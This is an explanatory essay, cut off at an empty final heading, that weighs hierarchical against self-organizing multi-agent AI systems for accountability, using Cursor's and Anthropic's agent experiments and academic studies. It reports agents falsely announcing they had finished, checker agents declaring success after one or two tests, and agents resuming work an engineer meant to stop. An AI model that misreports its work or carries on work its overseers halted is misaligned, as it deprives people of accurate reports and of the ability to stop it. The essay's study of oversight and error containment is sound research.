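# Hierarchical and self-organizing multi-agent AI systems: which can be held to account

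## What the two architectures are and what accountability asks of them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task or in a shared environment. Developers can organize one in two basic ways. In a hierarchical system, a coordinator agent assigns work to the others and may check what they return; a large system may have several levels of coordinators. In a self-organizing system, the agents choose their own tasks and roles, with or without a few fixed rules. Researchers mostly compare the two on accuracy, speed and cost. Accountability depends instead on whether, when the system does damage, anyone can find out how it happened, stop it, and make someone put it right.

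An agent here is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, using tools and reading the results. To fix a bug, for example, it opens a file, runs the code, reads the error message, edits a line and runs the code again, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes the loop in symbols. At step t the agent holds a history hₜ, the record of its actions so far and their results. Its decision rule π, which the language model supplies, picks the next action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the agent adds the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to its history to get hₜ₊₁. A model can read only so much text at once, so a long history eventually loses some of its contents. A group of agents has several histories, and usually no agent holds them all. Information passes between agents only as messages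 or files, often in shortened form.

Two further components are important for accountability. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists them as controls, which limit what an agent may access or require a person's approval, and logs, which record what the agent did. The loop will run without either, so a developer can leave both out.

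### Assignment, communication, acceptance

A multi-agent system's structure determines three things: assignment (who gives out the work), communication (who may talk to whom) and acceptance (who decides that a piece of work enters the shared result). A system can be hierarchical in one of these and flat in another, so "hierarchical" and "flat" are coarse labels. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly distinguishes control, information flow and task delegation, and points out that authority can be hierarchical while messages travel freely.

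*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), an experiment at Leiden University, comes close to isolating acceptance. It compares two teams of five agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. Both teams write reports on laptops with the same models, tools and data, and every agent reads from and writes to a shared board. The manager passes work along in both teams, but only one team's manager can reject work and require the worker to redo it, at most twice per run. The other team's manager can only comment.

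Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group with a different mix of the two architectures. The AI company gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. No leader controlled assignment or communication, but the arbiter controlled acceptance and therefore the group's final output.

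An agent's actual powers may also differ from its powers on paper. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes an agent's permission (the documents, tools and channels it can reach) from its privilege (the changes it may authorize, such as approving, publishing or halting work). Zhu argues that software outside the model has to enforce both, since instructions in a prompt are only proposals. For example, the Leiden manager's directives enter the worker's context as text, and a worker that ignored them would face no penalty.

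### The usual forms

In the simplest arrangement, several agents work in parallel without interacting, and a program then combines their outputs by joining them together, taking a vote or picking the best one. Kim and colleagues call these agents independent.

In a hierarchical system, a coordinator (also called an orchestrator, planner or hub) splits the task into subtasks and sends each one, with some background, to a worker. The worker runs its own loop and returns a condensed result. The coordinator accepts the result or sends it back, then combines the accepted pieces. Some workers are shut down after one subtask, while others are kept running for more. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works roughly like this, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), although its lead agent also does much of the work itself. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues,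 2026) gives Magentic-One as an example with a single coordinating agent and MDAgents as one with several levels.

In a self-organizing system, agents work as peers without a central coordinator. Each agent writes an answer, sends it to all the others, reads theirs and revises, repeating until the group agrees or reaches a limit on rounds. The number of messages grows quickly as agents are added. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* that n agents exchange n(n − 1) messages per round when each hears from all the others. Five agents therefore exchange 20 messages per round, whereas a coordinator with four workers needs four channels.

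Mixed systems keep the coordinator but also let some workers talk directly to each other, so they can share a useful discovery without passing it through the coordinator. According to Anthropic, in a common version a coordinator runs the overall job while the agents on one especially collaborative part of it read from and write to a shared store.

Agents can also coordinate without addressing one another, through a shared file, board or code base. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working on a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file into a common folder. If two agents try to claim the same task, the version-control software git forces the later one to choose again. The agent works on its own copy of the code, merges in the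 other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its text file. Carlini used no coordinator and set up no other channel between the agents. The agents merged their own work, but a person set limits on what they could merge. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks to keep such changes out.

Mao and colleagues use a queue of tasks and a log that agents can add to but cannot edit. The first agent to claim a task owns it. An agent that finds a fault in a shared result describes it in a new log entry, and the correction is added as another entry. The design has no central reviewer, and each agent submits its own complete solution. In a related design, the message bus, a router delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its topic, so communication goes through a central component even when nobody plans the sequence of work.

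| Form | Who assigns | Who may talk to whom | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | A person or program, in advance | Nobody, until the pooling | The pooling rule |
| Coordinator with workers | The coordinator | Each worker with the coordinator | The coordinator |
| Peers | The agents, in discussion | Everyone with everyone | The group, by agreement |
| Mixed | The coordinator | Workers with the coordinator, and some with each other | The coordinator |
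| Shared file, board or code base | Usually each agent, by claiming a task | Everyone, through the shared object | Each agent, a fixed test or a separate reviewer |

### Five agents repair a software library

Suppose a company publishes a software library (code that other programs reuse) for reading dates out of text. Bug reports have piled up, so an engineer there starts five agents to deal with them.

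With a coordinator, one agent reads the reports and splits them into four jobs: time zones, leap years, speed and documentation. It sends one job to each of the other four agents. The time-zone agent finds dates with no time zone and wrongly assumes that they are in Universal Time, when the library's users mean local time. It repairs the code accordingly and returns it with a three-line summary. The coordinator runs the tests, sends back the leap-year repair and accepts the time-zone repair. If the coordinator notices the assumption, the mistake goes no further. Otherwise, it passes the assumption on to the other agents as settled, and they write their parts to match. The coordinator then hands the library to the engineer, who releases it. Until the release, all assignment, communication and acceptance go through the coordinator.

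Without a coordinator, the reports sit on a shared board and the five agents claim them one at a time. The time-zone agent makes the same assumption, posts it on the board as a finding and merges its repair as soon as the tests pass, which they do because none contains a date without a time zone. The leap-year agent reads the finding and builds on it. The agent working on speed sees that the documentation contradicts the finding and posts an objection, but no rule requires agents to read objections before merging. When the board is empty the agents stop, and the engineer releases the library. Assignment and communication are flat here, and so is acceptance, except that the engineer wrote the tests and controls the release.

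A few weeks later a shop that uses the library starts sending out invoices with yesterday's date.

### The four parts of accountability

Scholars have never agreed on what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organizations that found 113 different conceptions of it. For groups of agents, it helps to divide accountability into four parts and ask an answerable question about each.

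Error containment means stopping one agent's mistake before other agents build on it or users receive it. In the library, the coordinator's check could have done this, and so could the objection on the board if anyone had been required to read it.

A system is traceable if an outsider can reconstruct from its records which agent did what, and on what basis. The basis is the harder part to reconstruct. A code history will show that the time-zone agent changed a certain line, but it may well not show that the leap-year agent wrote its own repair the way it did because of a note on the board. The log that Zhu proposes therefore stores the agent, task and time for each event, fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, and pointers to the evidence, but not the model's private reasoning. Even with complete records, someone still has to find the agent and the step that caused a failure, which is called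 failure attribution. For the invoices, the candidates are the agent that made the assumption, the coordinator that accepted its work, and the engineer whose tests had a gap.

Oversight requires that a person can see what the group is doing, approve or refuse it, and stop it while stopping still helps. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, from a person who approves every action, to one who approves only critical steps, to one who only observes and perhaps audits afterwards. In both runs, the engineer approves only the release. Whether that amounts to oversight depends on how much of the five agents' work the engineer can understand before approving it.

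Answerability means that an identified person or organization must explain what the system did and make good the harm. Some writers use the term only for the duty to explain. Cranefield and Oren report Fox's distinction between soft accountability, which is the power to demand answers, and hard accountability, which adds the power to sanction and compensate. The shop with the wrong invoices needs the hard kind, which an agent cannot supply because it has no money to pay the shop. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a single-owner rule into the organization of an agent team, but models fill the roles in that organization, so the answerable owner has to be a person or organization outside the team.

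Finding that owner may be hard. Cranefield and Oren describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to a failure that nobody can settle who was responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) observes that accountability frameworks from Roman law onward assume at least one identifiable party had enough involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility, but it disputes that assumption for highly autonomous agents.

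The four parts depend on one another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that traces cannot support oversight or liability unless they show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when somebody could have intervened. Still, a system can have one part without the rest. The company could apologize to the shop and pay for the invoices without ever learning which agent went wrong.

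### Why success at the task measures none of this

A benchmark score records whether the final result passed. If every user of the date library had meant Universal Time, both runs would have earned full marks with the unchecked assumption still in the code, the objection still unread and the engineer unaware. If the engineer had instead read the log halfway through, spotted the assumption and halted the agents, the run would have scored zero despite passing the tests for containment, traceability and oversight. Kim and colleagues, who compare architectures partly on how errors spread, complain that evaluations have looked exclusively at final accuracy. Carlini, who had a working compiler, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done.

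### Why open-source communities are evidence

Language-model agents are recent, and much of the evidence about them consists of scores. Open-source software offers a longer record of a similar problem. Strangers in different countries build programs together, often with no common employer and no boss who can order them to do anything. A contributor picks a problem, writes a change to the shared code and proposes it in a pull request. A maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes, merges it or refuses it. Contributors who cannot accept the maintainers' decisions may copy the project and develop the copy, called a fork, separately. Assignment is largely flat and communication largely open, but acceptance usually rests with a few people. Agents already work with the same tools. Carlini's agents shared code through git, and Anthropic had other groups of agents build a game through pull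 requests. Much open-source work is also done in public, and proposals, arguments and refusals stay on record, usually with a name or pseudonym attached. Researchers can therefore see how a community without command caught an error or let it through, and who had to deal with it afterwards.

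## The case for putting agents under a coordinator

Anthropic advises developers of AI agents to start with a coordinator for most uses. It argues that this form handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination effort.

The main argument for a coordinator is that it makes one agent responsible for the whole goal. When every agent picks its own task, each can do its part well while none of them makes sure that the parts add up to what the user wanted. A coordinator has the whole goal in its instructions and keeps assigning work until it judges the goal complete.

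A coordinator is supposed to have other benefits too. It can divide the work so that two workers don't do the same job. All results come back to it, so the system can check them in one place. A person can instruct and question one agent instead of many. Faults should also be easier to find. According to Anthropic, a developer can follow a coordinator's decisions in order, but needs careful logging to work out how one event set off a cascade across five agents that react to one another's messages.

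A coordinator can also help because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that does a large job alone must fit the overall goal, its place in the work and the details of the code within that limit. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, thinks this is why single agents drift during long jobs. If a coordinator only plans, details don't crowd out the goal, and a worker that never plans can give all its attention to one narrow piece. Lin suspects that this division of work matters more than the time saved by working in parallel.

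### Cursor's experiments

Lin works at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, and reached these views by trial and error. In late 2025 and early 2026, Cursor tried to get agents to build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept stopping to announce success. Lin then had an agent map out which parts of the browser depended on which others, and started agents by hand to build the parts in parallel. The work went faster but was not much better, because the agents could not communicate with each other or comment on the project as a whole.

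Cursor next tried a group of agents with equal status, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Each agent was supposed to read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record its progress there. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor made each agent lock the file before changing it, which kept the others out until it released the lock.

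Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting. Twenty of them did about as much work as one to three would have.

The lock caused some of this. The agents on Carlini's compiler had no coordinator either, but each task had a separate file, so they never had to queue. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole. They worked for long periods without making progress. This is the best evidence for the ownership argument, although it rests on Lin's observations of the runs, without figures.

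Cursor then separated the roles, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from February 2026. A planner set out the approach and the expected results. An executor was solely responsible for carrying out the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round. Lin says the roles gave agents "ownership and accountability", meaning that a particular agent had to see the plan through. This arrangement divides labor among the agents and leaves people answerable.

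The new roles solved many of the coordination problems but created two others. Each round lasted until its slowest worker finished. Because all the planning happened at the start of a round, agents that started in a bad direction could not correct course until the next one.

To fix this, Cursor removed the separate planner and the judge. The executor now planned as it went along and no longer had to wait for every worker. To keep the agents from drifting, Cursor told them to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, and to question their assumptions. The executor still behaved oddly. It paused at random, stopped running workers, did work itself, failed to merge changes properly and reported that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs. It had to plan, explore the code, do research, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, edit it, merge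 it and decide when to stop.

The final design spreads the coordinator's job over many agents. A root planner owns the user's whole request and writes no code. It can hand part of the request to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers or knowing about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report of what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan. The planner can then issue new tasks, even if it had considered its part finished.

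This system ran for a week without human intervention, produced more than a million lines of code and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). Lin says that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected flaws in the code.

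### A hierarchy without a central gate

In Cursor's final design, assignment and communication are hierarchical, but the acceptance of changes is not. A worker reports only to the planner that set its task. Cursor originally included an integrator, an agent that checked quality across the whole project and merged the workers' changes. Lin removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Workers then merged their own changes into the shared code, and a planner learned of a change from the worker's report but didn't have to approve it first.

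Cursor also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors before every commit. Under that rule, one typo could halt the system, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in one another's way. Without the rule, errors appeared and other agents soon fixed them. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant, and suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

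Lin doesn't give the rate, and even a low rate is only partly reassuring. Other agents will quickly fix an error that stops the program from running, because it blocks their own work, but the date library's mistake about time zones wouldn't block anyone. The integrator might have been the only agent able to notice such an error, and Cursor removed it for speed. So Cursor's experience supports giving every part of a job an owner, but it also shows developers abandoning the single point of checking that a hierarchy is supposed to provide.

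By July 2026 Cursor had reinstated some of the checks. Lin had written in January that workers could already handle conflicts between their changes themselves, but in July Lin wrote that they were bad at it and usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now settles these conflicts. Planners record design decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles the documents when two planners contradict each other. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits to it until an outside agent has split it up. Several agents also review the work from different angles. For example, one may see everything a worker did, while another sees only the finished code. These checks target specific places where trouble had occurred, and Lin does not describe a return to one agent that must approve everything.

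Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each write a version of SQLite, a database program, from the 835-page manual. Both systems used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system's runs passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite that the agents didn't know about, while the old system's runs passed between 11% and 77%. All the new system's runs eventually passed the whole suite.

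The two systems differed most clearly in the runs that used the model Grok 4.5. The old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, but much of that activity was agents undoing or colliding with one another's work. It had more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts.

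Both systems had planners and workers, so this experiment can't show that a hierarchy beats a group of equals. It does count against the usual argument that planners prevent duplicated work. In the old system, planners that were unaware of each other produced three separate SQL packages. Cursor now requires planners to make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. It changed many other things at the same time, so nobody can say how much this rule contributed to the improvement. Lin suspects that the reviewers were a major reason for it.

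The experiment also suggests that hierarchy can save money, because only the planners need an expensive model. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheap model as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both runs eventually passed every test.

All of this is Cursor's account of its own system. Lin reports no trial in which agents working as equals and agents in a hierarchy did the same task under the same conditions, and Cursor kept changing the prompts along with the structure. This matters because Lin believes the prompts affected the system's behavior more than the models or the surrounding software did. Anthropic did vary the structure while keeping the task the same, and found that telling agents to obey a "CEO" agent made little difference to the games they built.

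### Anthropic's research system and what followed

The success of an earlier hierarchy was easier to measure. In June 2025 Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the software behind Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its own history, in case the system truncates that history for length. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether more searches are needed. When none are, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. The lead agent assigns the work and decides whether to accept the results, and all communication goes through it.

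On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from having a coordinator. Groups of agents used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which companies measure and bill a model's work) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens by itself accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The group may therefore have done better largely because it searched more.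 Anthropic counts this as an advantage of the system, since agents with separate memories can together use more tokens than one agent has room for. But a group without a coordinator would have the same advantage, and Anthropic didn't report how such a group would have done with the same number of tokens.

Anthropic also learned from the system what a coordinator has to do to prevent duplicated work. At first the lead agent gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the prompts for how many to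 use.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about when to use such groups. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some teams spent months building elaborate systems and then found that a single agent with better instructions did just as well. In October Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while cutting cost and delay.

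Where Anthropic does use groups of agents, it has loosened the hierarchy. In the "agent teams" that Claude Code gained in February 2026, a lead agent delegates work but its teammates also coordinate with one another, according to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026).

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team. In November, Anthropic had one lead agent and 999 helpers write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, took 11 days and wrote a proof seven times as long.

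The lead agent was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts. The agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so assignment and communication were only partly hierarchical. A grader checked each proof submitted to the shared code, and acceptance depended on the result. Few other jobs allow such a dependable check. For instance, a computer could not have discovered from the date library's code that users meant local time.

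The new team used a newer model and started with 47 smaller results that the earlier team had already proved, so its speed shouldn't be credited to its lead agent. The earlier project also weakens the ownership argument, because better shared records did a job that Cursor gave to planners. The project's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of it and stopped collaborating effectively, much as Cursor's agents had when they were equals. Anthropic solved this with a shared map of the proof, which showed which statements depended on which others and which were ready for work. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones.

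Most agents in ordinary use work on a much smaller scale. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. When a person steps in that often, a coordinator has less to be responsible for.

### Objections to a coordinator

The most common objection is that a coordinator becomes a bottleneck. Cursor's integrator held up work, and so did the lead agent in Anthropic's research system, which waited for each batch of subagents to finish. One slow search could delay everything, and the lead agent could not redirect subagents while they ran. Developers can let the lead agent keep working while its subagents run, as Claude Code now does, but Anthropic warned in 2025 that this makes it harder to combine results and to keep errors from spreading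 between agents.

Information can also fail to reach the worker who needs it. If one worker finds a security flaw in a program's login code that affects another worker's review of the program's design, the coordinator has to see the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic reports that important details are often lost after several handoffs. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, Anthropic found that the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Adding layers of planners, as Cursor did, gives each planner less to handle but adds handoffs between the workers and the top planner.

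A coordinator also sees only what its workers report. The date library's coordinator had little chance of catching the time-zone assumption if the worker's summary left it out. Workers, in turn, depend on the coordinator for background. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* recounts a 2025 argument by Cognition, another company that builds AI programming tools, that it is hard to give every subagent the background it needs.

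Anthropic's answer is to divide work so that agents need to share little background. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, for example, because it already knows why it made each choice. A separate agent can still check the finished program, because it can test the program without knowing how another agent built it. These checkers tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so Anthropic explicitly tells them to run the complete set.

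A coordinator's limited view makes it less useful as the one agent people can question. Cursor's root planner doesn't know whether any worker has picked up its tasks, or which one. It could tell an engineer what it had asked for, but not which agent wrote a faulty line of code. To find that out, Cursor's staff could replay a timestamped log of every message, action and command output. Lin had set up the log before the first experiment with agents working as equals, and it would have worked without any planners.

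Plans also go stale, so Cursor's system kept planning throughout the job, using workers' reports to make constant corrections. This helps when the plan is wrong, but less when the original request is wrong. The basic structure of the first version of Cursor's browser could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the instructions that Cursor's own staff had written. A vague instruction to implement the web's technical standards led agents deep into features that hardly anyone uses. Having one agent to instruct is convenient, but a poor instruction to that agent affects every agent below it.

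Finally, the whole group depends on the coordinator. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved. A coordinator that accepts a mistake can pass it to every worker, a danger that researchers have tried to measure as error amplification. If the coordinator stops, the other agents stop too, whereas Anthropic points out that agents working from a shared store can carry on when one of them fails.

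## The case for letting agents organize themselves

An agent that has just opened a file, run the code and read the errors knows more about that part of the job than a coordinator that will see only a summary, so it may be better able to decide what to do next. Cursor started with agents of equal status for a similar reason. Lin thought planning ahead would be too rigid, because the path through a large project is ambiguous and the right division of the work isn't obvious at the start.

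Agents are also supposed to be able to change roles without retraining. A company has to retrain an accountant to work as an engineer, but an agent can review security on one task and write documentation on the next. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that developers who assign fixed roles copy a human limitation onto software that lacks it. Some agents specialize without being told to, as Anthropic's 45 agents did when they searched for security flaws.

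Finally, the work should continue if any one agent fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auction as one way to arrange this. Each agent estimates how well it could do a task and bids for it. A busy agent loses to one that can start sooner, and if the winner fails, the system offers the task to the remaining agents.

These arguments are about getting work done. They also bear on accountability, though less directly, mainly because an agent close to a problem might notice a mistake that a coordinator would miss.

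### Using what one agent knows

Local knowledge helps a group only if the agent that has it shares it and the others act on it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all the agents favored the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents were enough to show that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

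The agents working on the date library failed in a similar way when they merged their work without reading the objection on the board. A coordinator could make the same mistake, but the experiment shows that leaving decisions to the agents closest to the relevant knowledge is not enough. Mythos 5's lead over the other models suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

Auctions have a related weakness, because language models often overrate their own abilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends basing bids partly on an agent's past success. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to bid better. Three agents, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith, had to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. At each turn, all three bid and the highest bidder acted. The researchers replayed turns that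 more than one agent had wanted, this time letting the runner-up act, and trained the original winner toward whichever bid had led to the better outcome.

With trained bids, the group earned an average reward of 41.5. When the agents were equally skilled at the game but their bids were untrained, it earned 27.2, not much more than the 23.8 it earned when they took turns. So the agents' judgment of when they were needed added little until the researchers trained it. The researchers also fixed the three roles in advance, so this result supports letting agents choose when to act, but not letting them choose their roles.

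### When an agent fails

The resilience argument has some support. Dochkina removed agents from groups of 32, sometimes at random and sometimes the best-connected one, and found that the quality of the work recovered within one round. Xu and colleagues found that larger groups lost less performance than smaller ones when agents dropped out. But removing the coordinator doesn't by itself make a group resilient. When Dochkina scored different ways of organizing a group for resilience, groups with a coordinator scored 0.774 and fully autonomous groups scored 0.589.

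In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs. A flat workflow still succeeded 53.0% of the time, against 3.2% for a hierarchical one. Self-organization can't explain the difference, because the agents had fixed roles in both workflows. The difference may come from a second route in the flat workflow, by which a worker's evidence could reach the agent that made the final decision. When the researchers interfered with earlier messages, before the worker handed over its evidence, the flat workflow had almost no advantage. A developer could presumably add a second route to a hierarchy too.

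Agents can also keep working but make mistakes. This is a greater danger for accountability than an agent going missing, because others can notice a gap more easily than an error in work that looks finished, like the time-zone repair. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that deliberately introduced errors reduced accuracy by 5.5 points in hierarchical groups, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in chains of agents. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical groups to a higher-level agent that saw several agents' answers to the same subtask. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date, but comparing independent answers could still help newer models.

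Resilience also has a benefit and a risk for oversight. If other agents pick up a lost agent's work, an engineer can stop one misbehaving agent without halting the job. But the others may pick up the work the engineer was trying to stop.

### No rules or a few rules

Supporters of self-organization can mean two different things by it. One is that capable agents need no structure at all, only a place to leave their work. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gives this view some support. Two of its four agents each had half of a computation, and the other two had tasks of their own. All four could write to a shared store, but nobody told them it was shared or asked them to collaborate. They coordinated through the store anyway, and a second researcher who rebuilt the experiment from a written description got the same result. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination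 through traces left in shared surroundings, and first described it in termites building nests. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, mentions a swarm that organized itself inside a test environment that summer.

Agents that compete for a shared resource do worse without rules. When Anthropic gave agents a shared job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Using copies of the same model makes the problem worse, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate code branches the same name.

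The other view is that agents need a few fixed rules and should be free within them. A rule might set the order in which agents act or how they claim a task, but let them choose what to do. Lin, who ended up with a hierarchy, also thinks the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

### Dochkina's experiment

Dochkina used more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents to find where in the middle it lies. The tasks were invented business problems. The easiest concerned a single subject, such as a security review, and the hardest involved conflicting interests, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the head of finance. Dochkina tested eight protocols, or sets of rules for working together, and reports four in detail.

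In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role and a phase of the work. They then do their parts in parallel. In Sequential, the agents act one at a time in a fixed order. Each agent reads everything the earlier ones have produced for this task, chooses its own role, and contributes or sits out. In Broadcast, the agents announce their intended roles, read one another's announcements, and then make their final decisions. In Shared, the agents can look up who took which role on previous tasks, but they all decide at the same time, without seeing what the others are doing now.

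A language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. Dochkina added the four grades and divided by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Who chooses roles | What an agent can see of the others | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each agent | Finished work on this task | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
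| Broadcast | Each agent | Intentions for this task | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | Each agent | Roles on earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest task levels. The later test used 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the second-hardest level, where Sequential's lead was about 1.7 of the 16 points. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, gained about 12% from Sequential in the same test.

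Dochkina compares Sequential to a sports draft, in which each team picks after seeing all the earlier picks and can fill the remaining gaps. Dochkina argues that finished work is a better guide than intentions, which can change; past roles, which may not suit the present task; or a coordinator's plan, which is limited by one agent's judgment.

The results don't support dropping structure. Dochkina fixed the order in which agents in the winning groups worked, and the groups with the most freedom came last, well behind those with a coordinator. Dochkina accepts this and argues for a mix of control and autonomy.

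It is less clear that free choice of roles produced the gain. Agents in Sequential could read finished work, while the coordinator's workers could not because they worked in parallel. A group with assigned roles might have done just as well if its members had worked in turn and read one another's output, but none of the four protocols tests this.

Dochkina's coordinator also did much less than most. It made a plan at the start, but unlike the coordinators at Anthropic and Cursor, it had no later step for responding to the results. Dochkina therefore tested hierarchical assignment without hierarchical acceptance, the check that is one of the main reasons for having a coordinator. Sequential also has a practical drawback, because its sixteen agents have to work one after another, whereas a coordinator's workers can all start as soon as the plan is ready.

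Dochkina tested the largest groups in a different part of the study, on the easiest tasks. Quality was about the same with 64 agents (0.964) as with 256 (0.967), while the cost rose 4.6 times. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups didn't take part. Dochkina sees this as a strength, since no one told them to hold back, but it also suggests that most of the extra agents weren't needed.

Dochkina concludes that only strong models can organize themselves, and the evidence for this is mixed. In one test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with free roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. However, GLM-5 scored 12.2% higher under Sequential, where agents also choose their roles, than under Coordinator. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, also did better under Sequential. Sequential agents work in a fixed order and see the work already finished, which may make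 up for some of the judgment a weaker model lacks.

Language models did all the grading, and Dochkina warns that they may favor longer answers. No one has yet checked the results with human graders or run a trial on real work. Sequential also did much worse on the hardest tasks, where Claude's score fell from 0.875 to 0.594. Those tasks involve conflicts between people's interests, so they are the ones where someone is most likely to ask who decided what.

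None of these scores measures accountability. Dochkina recorded compliance failures and errors, but only as part of an overall index that mostly reflects other things. The experiment didn't test whether one agent's mistake spread to the next, although every later agent in Sequential reads that agent's output. It also didn't test whether an outsider could work out afterwards which agent had done what. Role names would be a poor guide, since groups of eight agents invented 5,006 of them.

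### Leaving procedures to the agents

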